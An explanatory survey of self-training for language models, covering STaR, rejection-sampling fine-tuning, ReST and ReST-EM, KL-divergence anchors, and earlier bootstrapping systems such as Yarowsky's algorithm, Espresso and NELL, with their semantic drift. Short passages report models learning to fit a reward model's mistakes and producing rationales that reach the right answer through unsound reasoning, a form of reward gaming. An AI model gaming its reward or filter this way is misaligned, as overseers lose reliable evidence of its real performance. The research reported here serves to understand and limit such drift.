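# Training language models on their own filtered outputs, and how far repeated rounds take them from human examples

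## The self-training loop and its human starting point

Self-training is a way of improving a machine-learning model using its own output. Developers of a language model usually start by training it to imitate text that people wrote. They then have it attempt a batch of problems, often many times each, discard the attempts that fail some test, and train the model on the rest. The new model attempts the next batch, and the cycle repeats. People have applied the general idea since the 1960s. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), an early version for reasoning in language models, trained a model on its own worked explanations, keeping only those that ended in the right answer.

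Self-training is attractive mainly because human examples are expensive. Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Training*, cite a single mathematics corpus that needed about 800,000 human judgements of individual reasoning steps. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, give another reason, which is that once a model is about as good as its supervisors, it may have little left to learn from their feedback. Under their definition, self-improvement must run without continuing human correction and each round must build on the results of earlier ones, but a separate program or a second model can do the judging.

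### One round, step by step

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer y to a problem x gives the probability of that answer, π(y|x). The model therefore defines a probability distribution over answers to each problem, and training changes that distribution. Imitation training raises the probability of human demonstrations (text, solutions or moves that people made). The base model, π0, is the model after imitation training and before any self-training.

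Suppose π0 has a 5% chance of solving a particular arithmetic problem. (The model that Zelikman and colleagues started from got fewer than 1% of two-digit additions right.) Developers sample 32 answers, as *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) did for each mathematics problem. On average, 1.6 are correct. The filter, here an answer key, keeps the correct answers and discards the others. Training on these, together with correct answers to thousands of other problems, gives π1, which might solve this problem half the time. That is one round, and the model after round t is πt. This method is usually called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Singh and colleagues also kept no more than ten solutions to any one problem, so that easy problems would not dominate the training data.

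The filter does most of the interesting work. Without it, the model would be training on a fair sample of what it already does.

### Where the schemes differ

In most loops, people still set the problems. Singh and colleagues used 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 2,342 programming problems. They list the need to collect such a set for every new task as a limitation. Sick and colleagues think the choice of problems matters more than it seems to, because whoever picks them also decides what the model can learn. Their method gives the model only topic names, such as "Abstract Algebra", and has it write the question, a rationale and a candidate answer.

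The loop also needs a way to judge outputs, such as an answer key for mathematics or a set of tests for programs. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) list other options, including written principles, a majority vote over several samples, and the model acting as its own judge. They regard the quality of the filter as the bottleneck, and warn that a model that judges its own outputs may amplify its biases. A filter that judges correctness is called a verifier, and it is exact if it never errs. An answer key is exact only about final answers, so it can accept solutions with unsound reasoning. Singh and colleagues got many more such solutions when they used a technique from STaR, in which the model is shown the correct answer and asked for a solution that leads to it.

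Each round can either retrain the original model or continue from the latest one. Zelikman and colleagues went back to the original model in every round to avoid overfitting, and *Better, Faster* (2026) describes a recent loop for reasoning models that does the same. ReST instead continues from the latest model, as do Sick and colleagues. Singh and colleagues, who adapted ReST, compared the two options. They found similar scores on the kind of programming problem used in training, but substantially better scores on a separate programming test when each round restarted from the base model. Restarting is a limited safeguard against drift, because the training data still come from the latest model and its habits can return through them.

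Developers can keep human solutions in the training mix or leave them out. ReST added them to each round's data. Singh and colleagues left them out, arguing that human solutions are not always the best ones to learn from and not always available. Training without them still depends on people. Zelikman and colleagues put about ten human-checked worked examples in the prompt, and used human questions and answers for the commonsense part of their work. Even the method that Sick and colleagues call data-free starts with a model already trained on a large amount of human text.

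### Measuring how far a model has moved

KL divergence is the average log-ratio between the probabilities that two models give to an output, with the outputs drawn from the first model:

KL(π1‖π0) = Σ π1(y|x) · ln[π1(y|x) / π0(y|x)]

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. If training raised the chance of a correct answer to the earlier arithmetic problem from 5% to 50% and changed nothing else about how the model writes, KL(π1‖π0) would be 0.5·ln(0.5/0.05) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.95), or about 0.83 nats. The measure is not symmetric, and KL(π0‖π1) would be about 0.49 nats. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, interpret KL(π1‖π0) as the evidence an observer should expect to gain about which of the two models is producing the outputs when it is π1.

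Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. In the example, the event is "the answer is correct", and the distance is 0.45. This measure is easier to picture than KL divergence, but it is less sensitive to changes in the probability of rare events. Raising an event's probability from 50% to 51% and raising it from one in a million to 1% both give a total variation distance of about 0.01, but the KL divergence is about 0.0002 nats in the first case and 0.08 nats in the second. This is a strong reason for someone worried about rare disasters to prefer KL.

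The support of a distribution is the set of outputs with more than zero probability. This notion is nearly useless for language models because the function that produces their probabilities never gives exactly zero. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the support therefore includes every finite string the generation rules allow, including correct proofs that nobody will ever see the model write. Some sampling rules do cut off unlikely tokens. Singh and colleagues, for example, sampled only from the 40 most likely tokens at each step. The useful notion in practice is the effective support, the set of outputs likely enough to appear in a stated, feasible number of samples.

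If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. At s = 5% and n = 32, that chance is 81%, so a round will probably produce a correct solution to train on. At s = 0.01%, it is 0.3%, so the round will almost always produce none, although 100,000 attempts would almost certainly produce at least one. Any claim about effective support therefore needs to specify the number of samples.

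The same formula underlies pass@k, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of k sampled attempts. For the example problem, pass@1 is 5%, pass@10 is 40% and pass@100 is over 99%.

Many training schemes also keep the model close to a reference, called its anchor. The term comes from *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021), where the anchor was a model of human play. In the usual arrangement for language models, as described in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the anchor is a frozen copy of the model from the end of imitation training, and a penalty applies to KL divergence from it. This anchor is fixed, but some schemes use one that moves during training. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), for instance, replaces the anchor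 with the current model whenever the KL divergence between them passes a threshold.

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* why the choice of anchor matters. A fixed anchor confines the search to a region around π0. If the anchor becomes the latest model after every round, each step is still limited, but the steps can add up to a large distance from π0. In the running example, a strict limit of 0.1 nats from a fixed anchor would cap the success rate at about 17%, however many rounds followed. With a moving anchor, the same limit would allow 17% after one round, 36% after two and 58% after three.

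### Distance, ability and human-likeness

Three questions about a self-trained model are easy to confuse but can have quite different answers: how far it has moved from the human data, whether it has become more capable, and whether it still behaves as a person might.

A model can move far from π0 without improving. If training taught π0 to end every answer with a stock phrase that it had almost never used, the total variation distance would be close to 1, but the success rate could still be 5%. Moving away from π0 can also bring the model closer to people. Suppose that 60% of people solve the arithmetic problem. Rounds that raise the model's success rate from 5% to 60% make it more like people in this respect, and only later rounds that raise it further make it less like them.

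In a similar case from chess, Jacob and colleagues started with Maia, an engine trained only to predict human moves, and added a search that looked ahead while staying close to Maia's predictions. For players rated around 1900, Maia alone predicted 53.2% of moves, and adding the search raised this to 54.3%. When the search could depart much further from Maia, accuracy fell to 52.4%. In both chess and Go, some search settings won more than 90% of games against the raw imitation model and still predicted human moves better than it did. Strong human players look ahead, and imitation alone had captured this poorly.

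Performing well and behaving like a human are usually conflicting goals. Game engines that learn by playing themselves reach superhuman strength with moves that people find hard to understand. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025) describes the same conflict in reinforcement learning generally, where imitation makes agents more human-like but the quality of the demonstrations often limits how well they perform.

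"More able" is ambiguous. Wu and colleagues studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is similar to the loop. A checker scores each attempt, and training favours the successful ones. On a hard graph-colouring task, the trained model solved 96% of questions in one attempt, against 12% for the model it came from. With 2,048 attempts each, both solved all of them. On a task about counting legs, the trained model solved 28% in one attempt, against 4% for the original, but with 1,024 attempts it solved 30%, against 40%. A user who wants one good answer would call the leg-counting result an improvement, while someone interested in what the model can solve at all would call it a loss.

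People who hope that imitation will keep an AI system safe care most about how far self-training takes a model from human behaviour. They reason that people almost never do certain catastrophic things, so a good enough imitator will almost never do them either. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) proves a version of this for an idealised learner that asks the human demonstrator for help when it is unsure. *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a proposal from the AI safety company Conjecture, has a similar appeal. It suggests building emulations of human-like things and aiming for systems whose behaviour has predictable bounds. Self-training begins with an imitator, π0, and then changes it, so any assurance that comes from the imitation depends on a very tight limit to the change. A cap of 0.1 nats on the KL divergence from π0 would let an outcome with a one-in-a-million chance under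 π0 rise to about 1.2%, and a cap of 0.001 nats would still let it rise to about one in 4,400. π0 is also only an approximation of people, and Cohen and colleagues show that a model close to π0 need not be close to people. If people never take some action and π0 gives it a tiny probability, a trained model can match π0 exactly and still be at an infinite KL divergence from the people that π0 imitates.

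## Semantic drift in bootstrapping before deep learning

By the mid-1990s, computational linguists were using a method they called bootstrapping, running self-training loops that started from a handful of human examples. The outputs were labels for raw text. There was usually no answer key, so programs filtered the labels mostly by their own confidence in them. These systems were simple enough for researchers to trace individual mistakes from round to round and, in one case, to work out mathematically where the loop would end up.

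### From two seed words to a classifier

In *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, Yarowsky (1995) set out to separate the senses of ambiguous words without a large hand-labelled training set. The main example was "plant", which can mean a living thing or a factory and occurred 7,538 times in the text. The method relies on two regularities, that nearby words usually indicate which sense is meant and that a word rarely changes sense within a document. In 37,232 hand-labelled examples, words that appeared more than once in a document had that document's majority sense 99.8% of the time.

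Yarowsky picked one seed word for each sense of "plant", "life" for living plants and "manufacturing" for factories, and labelled every occurrence of "plant" that had one of them nearby. This labelled 82 occurrences as living plants and 106 as factories, and left 98% unlabelled. The program then looked for other words that separated the two groups, such as "animal" for living plants and "employee" for factories. It ranked these clues by the logarithm of P(living | clue) / P(factory | clue).

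Next, the program classified each occurrence by the single strongest clue near it and kept the labels whose probability exceeded a threshold. If one sense dominated a document, the program could apply that sense to the other occurrences there. The labels it kept became the training data for the next round, and the loop stopped when the labels no longer changed.

Across twelve ambiguous words, this method averaged 90.6% accuracy with two seed words each, and 94.8% with seeds from dictionary definitions. Applying the document rule in every round raised the 94.8% to 96.5%, slightly above the 96.1% for a similar classifier trained on hand-labelled data. The choice of seeds could matter a lot, as with "sake", where accuracy was 59.6% with two seed words and 95.8% with dictionary seeds.

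By the end of the run on "plant", the phrase "plant growth" and the word "car" nearby had overtaken the seed words at the top of the list of clues. Moving away from the human starting point helped, partly because the program removed an occurrence's label if later evidence pushed its probability below the threshold. Some strong but misleading clues could still become entrenched, so Yarowsky tried to dislodge them by widening the window of nearby words and randomly varying the threshold.

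### What the algorithm optimises

Abney (2004), in *Understanding the Yarowsky Algorithm*, asked what quantity this loop improves. The proposed answer was a measure of disagreement between the current labels and the classifier's predictions:

H = Σₓ Σⱼ φₓ(j) · ln[1/πₓ(j)]

Here πₓ(j) is the classifier's probability that occurrence x has sense j. For a labelled occurrence, φₓ(j) is 1 for the current label and 0 for the other senses. For an unlabelled one, it is 1 divided by the number of senses. If there are two senses and the classifier's probability for each is 0.5, an unlabelled occurrence adds 0.69 to H. Once the occurrence is labelled "living" and the classifier's probability for that sense is 0.9, it adds only 0.11, even if the word actually means a factory.

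Each round has two steps, one fitting the predictions to the labels and the other fitting the labels to the predictions. Abney proved that, in a modified version of the algorithm, H falls in every round until it reaches a point where its gradient is zero. In this version, a labelled occurrence never becomes unlabelled again (though its label can change), an occurrence gets a label whenever its prediction departs from an even split, and a different procedure learns the clues. For versions closer to the original, Abney proved only that an upper bound on H falls, and proved nothing about the exact original. *Analysis of Semi-Supervised Learning with the Yarowsky Algorithm* (2012) later extended the results to some of Abney's other algorithms.

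The upper bound can be zero even when some labels are wrong. Suppose we link any two occurrences that share a clue, and follow the links to form groups. The bound reaches zero when everything within each group has the same label, which is possible only if no group contains seeds for different senses. If a group contains only "living" seeds, labeling every factory in it a living plant adds nothing to the bound. The algorithm therefore favors consistent labels, and it is accurate only to the extent that those labels are also correct.

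### Patterns, instances and drift

*Learning Dictionaries for Information Extraction by Multi-Level Bootstrapping* (Riloff and Jones, 1999) used a related loop to build lists of places, companies and weapons. The program scored the patterns that surround phrases by (F/N) · log₂F, where N is the number of different phrases a pattern picks out and F is the number of those already on the list. It then adopted the top pattern, added all of its phrases to the list and rescored the remaining patterns.

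To learn words for places, the program started with ten seeds, including "nicaragua" and "city", and 1,500 news articles about terrorism. The first pattern it chose was "headquartered in X", which scored 1.19 because three of the four phrases it extracted were already known. It correctly added San Miguel. The fifth pattern, "shot in X", scored 0.97, with five known phrases out of twelve. It added some real places, but also "head", "back" and "left side". One of the five known phrases, Soyapango, had been added in the third round. That addition was correct, but the program would have given a wrong one the same weight. An answer key would have helped because it comes from outside the loop, so new outputs can be checked against it.

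To make the method more robust, Riloff and Jones added an outer loop that kept only the five best-supported phrases from each run and then started again. The lists still got worse. For companies, 78% of the phrases on the list were right after ten outer rounds and 46% after fifty. These percentages understate the decline because they include the more accurate early additions. Only nine of the 43 phrases added in the last ten rounds were right.

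Semantic drift is the gradual shift of a bootstrapped category away from the meaning of its seeds. McIntosh and Curran (2009), in *Reducing semantic drift with bagging and distributional similarity*, credit the term to Curran, Murphy and Scholz (2007). In a standard example, a program building a list of women's first names adds Rose and Iris and then starts adding other flowers, or adds Ruby and Pearl and then starts adding other gemstones. Rose and Ruby are first names, so drift can begin before the program makes a mistake.

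### Why the seeds can stop mattering

Pantel and Pennacchiotti (2006), in *Espresso*, proposed a bootstrapping system that could use generic patterns, which find many correct phrases along with many irrelevant ones. Espresso gives a pattern a high reliability score if it occurs with reliable instances, and an instance a high score if it occurs with reliable patterns. Komachi, Kudo and colleagues (2008), in *Graph-based Analysis of Semantic Drift in Espresso-like Bootstrapping Algorithms*, worked out what happens when a program applies this circular definition repeatedly.

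They simplified Espresso by letting it run until the scores settled and by carrying every instance forward. Let i₀ be a list of instance scores with 1 for each seed and 0 for everything else. Let M be a matrix whose entries measure how strongly each pattern (row) goes with each instance (column). A round first computes pattern scores, p = Mi/|I|, and then new instance scores, i = Mᵀp/|P|, where |I| and |P| are the numbers of instances and patterns. Substituting one equation into the other shows that each round multiplies the instance scores by the same matrix, A = MᵀM/(|I||P|). After n rounds, up to rescaling,

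iₙ = Aⁿi₀

An eigenvector of A is a list of scores that A rescales without changing their proportions, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. Any i₀ is a sum of eigenvectors, c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …, so

Aⁿi₀ = c₁λ₁ⁿv₁ + c₂λ₂ⁿv₂ + …

The term with the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, eventually outgrows the rest. If shared patterns connect all the instances, directly or through other instances, v₁ has only positive entries and c₁ cannot be zero. The seeds affect only the amounts c₁, c₂ and so on, so every choice of seeds leads to the same final ranking, given by the principal eigenvector v₁.

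Komachi and colleagues describe a list of tourist destinations that starts with Geneva and Bali, picks up patterns involving "photos" and ends up including Britney Spears. For a two-by-two version, suppose "flights to X" occurs once with Geneva and never with Spears, while "photos of X" occurs once with Geneva and twice with Spears. Then M has rows (1, 0) and (1, 2), and MᵀM has rows (2, 2) and (2, 4). The table omits division by |I||P| = 4 because it would not affect the ranking.

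| Round | Geneva : Spears, seed is Geneva | Geneva : Spears, seed is Spears |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 0 | 0 : 1 |
| 1 | 2 : 2 | 2 : 4 |
| 2 | 8 : 12 | 12 : 20 |
| 3 | 40 : 64 | 64 : 104 |

In both columns, the ratio of Geneva to Spears approaches 1:1.618. With Geneva as the only seed, Spears equals Geneva after one round and exceeds it from the second. The eigenvalues are about 5.24 and 0.76, so the relative influence of the seed shrinks about sevenfold per round. If "photos of X" never occurred with Geneva, Spears would stay at zero, but a single shared pattern is enough to give it a positive score.

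Komachi and colleagues then ran a test on real text, using a data set with 394 occurrences of the word "bank" in ten senses. They ran the loop with each test occurrence as the only seed and predicted the most common sense among the highest-scoring training occurrences. From the ninth round on, simplified Espresso predicted the most frequent sense, the bank of a river, whatever the seed.

The full Espresso system has a filter that carries forward only high-scoring instances and patterns. A version that kept 100 instances and 20 patterns at first, then gradually relaxed both limits, ended with 77.3% accuracy on "bank", ten percentage points better than always guessing the most frequent sense. But accuracy had started falling after the seventh round, and most of the loss was in the rarer senses. The table gives recall (the percentage of occurrences of each kind that the program labelled correctly)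 and overall results for all the nouns in the data set.

| Method | "Bank", most frequent sense | "Bank", other senses | All nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Espresso | 100.0 | 0.0 | 44.1 |
| Filtered Espresso, run to the end | 100.0 | 30.2 | 46.9 |
| Filtered Espresso, stopped after round 7 | 94.4 | 67.4 | 66.5 |
| Von Neumann kernel | 92.1 | 65.1 | 67.2 |
| Regularised Laplacian | 92.1 | 62.8 | 67.1 |

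The loss of rarer senses resembles model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on model-generated data lose rare content. On all nouns, the filter made little difference without early stopping, and both full runs did worse than always guessing the most frequent sense (54.5%). The principal eigenvector depends on how the program weights patterns, and it need not correspond to the most frequent sense or the correct one.

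Stopping early works because the seeds still have some influence, but it is hard to know when to stop. Komachi and colleagues chose the seventh round because it gave the best results, a choice that required labelled data.

The two kernels in the table avoid this choice. The von Neumann kernel adds up the results of all rounds, A + βA² + β²A³ + …, where A is MᵀM without the division and β is small so that the early rounds count most. The regularised Laplacian also discounts instances that generic patterns connect to many others. Its formula is (I + βL)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix, L is D − A, and D contains each instance's total connection strength. In the Geneva example with β = 0.1, the von Neumann kernel still puts Spears ahead, by 1.25 to 1, but the Laplacian puts Geneva ahead by 6 to 1. Like the fixed anchors in language-model training, both kernels keep the starting point in the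 calculation however many rounds they include.

### NELL and the cost of keeping mistakes

Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues built the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL) to run bootstrapping on the web indefinitely (*Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, 2010). They gave it 123 categories, such as cities and birds, and 55 relations, such as which athlete plays for which team, with 10 to 15 seed examples for each. In 67 days, NELL completed 66 rounds and added 242,453 facts, or "beliefs", to its database.

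Human judges checked 100 of NELL's beliefs from each third of the run and found that 90% were correct in rounds 1–22, 71% in rounds 23–44 and 57% in rounds 45–66. The sampling error on each figure is at most about ten percentage points, too small to explain the decline. Since NELL added beliefs at a fairly steady rate, these percentages imply roughly 9,000 false beliefs in the first third and 33,000 in the last.

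Carlson and colleagues attribute part of the decline to the easiest facts coming first. They also found that mistakes led to further mistakes, the kind of error growth that the theory of gradual self-training is meant to bound. Unlike the word-sense program, NELL never withdrew a belief, so a mistake could keep producing bad patterns for the rest of the run. Errors were spread very unevenly across categories. In the last third of the run, the judges found 96% of sampled beliefs about cities correct, but none of the 25 sampled beliefs about card games. Web spam had contaminated the card-game category, which had 2,472 additions in the last third, up from 552 in the second.

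### Independent evidence and competing categories

One of NELL's defences against drift was to combine components that used different evidence, such as the text around a phrase, lists and tables on web pages, and the form of the phrase itself. If two components each make a particular mistake 10% of the time, independently of each other, both will make it 1% of the time. NELL accepted a candidate belief only if one component gave it high confidence or several supported it, and more than half of the accepted beliefs had support from several.

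However, their errors were not fully independent. NELL had correctly classified cookies as baked goods, and this led two components to the same error. The text component learned the pattern "X are enabled in" from cookies and used it to propose "persistent cookies" as a baked good. The component that examined the form of phrases had learned that names of baked goods often end in "cookies", so it also supported the candidate. The text component's probability estimates were also optimistic. It gave a candidate found by c patterns a probability of 1 − 0.5ᶜ, so four patterns were enough to pass the 90% threshold for acceptance without other support, even if all four had a common origin.

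Co-training, which Blum and Mitchell introduced in 1998, divides the features of each example into two views and trains a classifier on each, with each classifier supplying labels for the other. For a web page, one view might be the words on the page and the other the words in links to it. As Abney points out, the method requires the views to be conditionally independent given the label. Among pages with the same label, the words on a page must not help predict the words in the links. One classifier's mistakes then look like random noise in the other view, which a learner can average out with enough examples. Yarowsky's algorithm doesn't need this assumption, so it applies to more kinds of data, but it lacks this protection against mistaken labels.

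Mutual exclusion instead grows many categories at once and makes them compete. *Experiments in Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping* (Murphy and Curran, 2007) describes a version that discards any term or pattern that would be added to more than one category in the same round. If a program were building lists of both tourist destinations and celebrities, "photos of X" would fit both, and discarding it would cut the link between Geneva and Spears. The method assumes that every term belongs to only one category, which is false, since "French" is both a nationality and a language. Murphy and Curran acknowledge this but find that the assumption reduces drift anyway. It helps most when a rival category exists to catch the unwanted terms, so they also added categories called "stop classes" for known problem areas. In ten runs with the categories in random order, the stop classes raised average accuracy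 among the top 50 terms from 69% to 75%.

Drift also depends on which correct seeds are chosen. McIntosh and Curran built lists for ten biomedical categories and tried ten random sets of correct seeds. With BASILISK, an earlier bootstrapping algorithm, average precision over the first 100 terms ranged from 58.3% to 78.8%. They reduced errors through bagging, which means running the program many times with different seeds and ranking terms by how many of the resulting lists include them. This helps because correct terms tend to appear in many lists, while the errors vary with the seeds.

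They also devised a test for drift. The program divides a candidate term's average similarity to the first n terms on the list by its average similarity to the latest m terms, and rejects the candidate if the ratio is below 0.2. The table shows the percentage of correct terms for a weighted form of mutual exclusion bootstrapping. Each kind of bagging used 50 runs, and the drift test used n = 100 and m = 5.

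| Method | Terms 1–200 | Terms 801–1,000 | First 1,000 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked seeds | 90.3 | 62.0 | 78.6 |
| Bagging, seeds known to be correct | 95.1 | 65.0 | 78.6 |
| Bagging, seeds from the program's own first list | 92.9 | 72.1 | 81.0 |
| Drift test after the run | 90.2 | 62.1 | 78.6 |
| Drift test in every round | 90.5 | 79.3 | 82.8 |

Using the program's own output as seeds worked well here, probably because the extra variety outweighed the errors. It lowered precision over the first 1,000 terms from 66.7% to 62.3% for BASILISK, whose first lists were less accurate. The drift test made almost no difference when McIntosh and Curran applied it to the finished list, because the bad terms had already brought in others. The same test raised precision among the last 200 terms by 17 percentage points when they applied it in every round.

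## Self-taught reasoning and rejection-sampling fine-tuning

Mathematics problems and quiz questions usually come with answers, unlike the raw text that the early bootstrapping programs labelled, so developers can discard a model's wrong answers in every round, even when the model is confident in them. Worked solutions are much scarcer, and since 2022 researchers have used the answers to get the missing reasoning from the model.

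### STaR, step by step

Zelikman and colleagues started with GPT-J, a publicly available model with six billion parameters, and several sets of questions with known answers. Their method, the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), repeats these steps:

1. Place about ten worked examples before each question. Each example has a question, a rationale (the reasoning written out in steps) and an answer, and the model tends to continue in the same format.
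2. Generate one rationale and answer for each question, always taking the most likely next token.
3. Keep the rationales that end in the correct answer.
4. For each question the model got wrong, mark the correct answer in the prompt and generate a new rationale. Keep it if it ends in that answer.
5. Delete the hint from these examples, so that they look as if the model had found the answer without help.
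6. Fine-tune the original GPT-J on everything kept in this round, and use the resulting model to generate the next round's rationales.

Zelikman and colleagues call the use of hints "rationalisation". They added it because, without hints, questions the model gets wrong contribute no training data, so the model stops improving once it stops solving new problems. For the question "Where do you put your grapes just before checking out?", the hint marks "grocery cart" as correct, and the model has to explain only why.

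Working backwards from an answer can also produce reasoning that does not support it. In *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) trained a separate model to write rationales given the correct answer. In one run, it learned to imitate the ordinary model's reasoning, right or wrong, and then append the correct answer. Its KL divergence from the ordinary model was about 0.61 nats over the reasoning and 42.5 nats over the final answer. STaR does not train a separate model, but its filter checks only the final answer, so it would accept such a rationale.

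### What STaR achieved and where it broke down

One round of STaR with rationalisation raised GPT-J's accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%. After 16 rounds, its accuracy on sums of up to five digits was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a GPT-J trained on 10,000 sums without any reasoning. Without rationalisation, the model improved in stages, generally doing badly on sums of a given length until it was good at sums one digit shorter.

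The other tests were CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The table shows the percentage of test questions that GPT-J answered correctly.

| Training | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None, worked examples in the prompt | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Known answers, no reasoning | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without rationalisation | 68.8 | 10.1 |
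| STaR with rationalisation | 72.5 | 10.7 |

The CommonsenseQA result nearly matched the 73.0% that other researchers had reached by training OpenAI's GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger, to give answers directly. The GSM8K result took 36 rounds without rationalisation and another ten with it. By then, the model had usable rationales for only 28.7% of the training problems, and 0.5 percentage points of that came from rationalisation.

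The loop also needs a model that can already solve some of the problems. Zelikman and colleagues could not get it started with GPT-2, an older and weaker model, even on arithmetic. They concluded that the base model must do better than chance when given worked examples.

Questions that are easy to guess cause a different problem, because lucky guesses pass the filter. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 20% of questions and guesses on the rest. If the questions are yes-or-no, it gets 60% right, and two-thirds of the rationales that pass are unsound. With five options, it gets 36% right, and 44% of the rationales that pass are unsound. If the answer can be any number, almost no guesses pass. Zelikman and colleagues listed filtering out bad reasoning on easily guessed questions as an open problem.

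When Zelikman and colleagues left the worked examples out of the prompt in later rounds, the rationales became less and less like the originals, which they called "drift". Drift isn't necessarily harmful, since it may free the model from the limits of ten examples. On GSM8K, the model used the same number of calculation steps as the human solution slightly more than half the time, and when the numbers differed it usually used fewer. Crowdworkers preferred STaR's commonsense rationales to human-written ones, but Zelikman and colleagues took this as a sign that good explanations are hard to get from people, and did not claim human-level reasoning.

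### Sampling many solutions

STaR attempts each question once, so it yields at most one solution per question to learn from. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, instead used a one-round version of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They trained a model on GSM8K's human solutions and then sampled 100 solutions to each problem. They discarded those with a wrong answer or a wrong calculation, and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. They then fine-tuned the pretrained model on the human solutions and the kept ones together.

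The table gives test accuracy in percent for five models from Meta's LLaMA family. It also gives the average number of solutions per training problem that had the correct answer, and how many of those were distinct.

| Model | Human solutions only | Sampled solutions added | Correct | Distinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 35.9 | 41.7 | 53.3 | 5.25 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 41.6 | 47.5 | 60.8 | 5.19 |
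| LLaMA 13B | 43.0 | 49.1 | 62.5 | 5.26 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 50.0 | 54.8 | 71.6 | 5.29 |
| LLaMA 33B | 54.6 | 54.5 | 88.7 | 2.78 |

The largest model, at 33B parameters, solved the training problems most often but gained nothing from its own solutions. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on the training problems, which led the model to keep producing the same few solutions. Two other results support this explanation. Training on all the correct solutions, including duplicates, worked about as well as training on only the distinct ones, and solutions pooled from the four smaller models improved the 33B model. Pooled solutions also raised LLaMA 7B's accuracy to 49.3%.

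Zelikman and colleagues found that drawing more varied samples made results worse, because more solutions reached the right answer through bad reasoning. Yuan and colleagues checked the calculations in their samples, which would have removed some such solutions. Phan and colleagues, who also drew varied samples, suggest that their base model was better than GPT-J and so produced good rationales more often.

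### ReST and a filter that people disagreed with

Translation has no answer key, so Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, filtered translations with a reward model, a model trained on human preferences to score outputs. Each round of ReST begins with a Grow step, in which the current model translates each sentence many times and developers add its translations to the human ones. In the Improve steps that follow, developers fine-tune the model on the translations that score above a threshold, then raise the threshold and fine-tune again. Sampling takes a lot of compute, so it makes sense to reuse each batch.

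On a German-to-English test, the model trained only on human translations had an average reward of 70.9 out of 100. Training on unfiltered Grow data raised this to 71.9, and four Improve steps raised it to 77.8. A second round, with three Improve steps, brought it to 83.1.

Human raters preferred every version of ReST to the original model, but they gave higher ratings to versions that stopped after one Grow step. Gulcehre and colleagues found that the reward model became less reliable as the translations diverged from the original model's, so further rounds could train the model to fit the reward model's mistakes. They suggested correcting the reward model with new human ratings between rounds. Unlike a reward model, an answer key does not become less accurate about final answers as the model changes.

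### ReST-EM and expectation-maximisation

Singh and colleagues simplified ReST for problems with a right answer. Their version, ReST-EM, replaces the rising threshold with a single pass-or-fail filter. They showed that it approximates expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method for fitting a model when some of the data are hidden. In ReST-EM, success is observed and the solution that led to it is hidden.

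Let s be the probability that the current model, πt, solves a given problem. For any distribution q that contains only correct solutions,

ln s ≥ −KL(q‖πt)

The expectation step sets q to πt restricted to its correct solutions, which makes the two sides equal. Sampling and filtering draw examples from this distribution. The maximisation step trains a new model to reduce KL(q‖π), which amounts to raising the average log-probability of the solutions that passed the filter.

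If s is 5%, KL(q‖πt) is ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. If training brings the divergence down to 1 nat, the inequality guarantees that the new success rate is at least e⁻¹, or 37%. The success rate therefore cannot fall unless training increases the divergence. In practice, samples are limited and training is imperfect, and the guarantee covers only the training problems.

Singh and colleagues' results on new problems show why this last restriction matters. On competition mathematics, their largest model reached 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many sampled solutions reached only 40.3%, so sampling again from an improved model helped somewhat. On programming, most of the gain came in the first round, and the second lowered test scores even though training scores kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since they had about a third as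 many programming problems as mathematics problems.

They also compared training on the model's solutions with training on human ones, using one solution per problem for the same 5,000 or so mathematics problems. The model's solutions worked better, and they tentatively suggest this is because those solutions were closer to what the model already tended to write. A smaller model improved more from the larger model's solutions than from its own, probably because the larger model had solved more of the problems.

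Sampling from a stronger model has since become common. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) describes rejection-sampling fine-tuning as using a teacher such as GPT-4 to generate the solutions. The filter is the same, but the trained model partly imitates its teacher, so its distance from human examples no longer results from self-training alone.

### Learning from wrong answers

All these methods throw away the failed attempts. In *V-STaR*, Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used these attempts to train a verifier. They ran three rounds with 16 attempts per problem, adding the correct solutions to the generator's training data and pairing correct with incorrect ones for the verifier. Training on these pairs raised the probability the verifier gave to the correct solution relative to the incorrect one. At test time, the generator wrote many solutions and the verifier picked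 the one it gave the highest probability.

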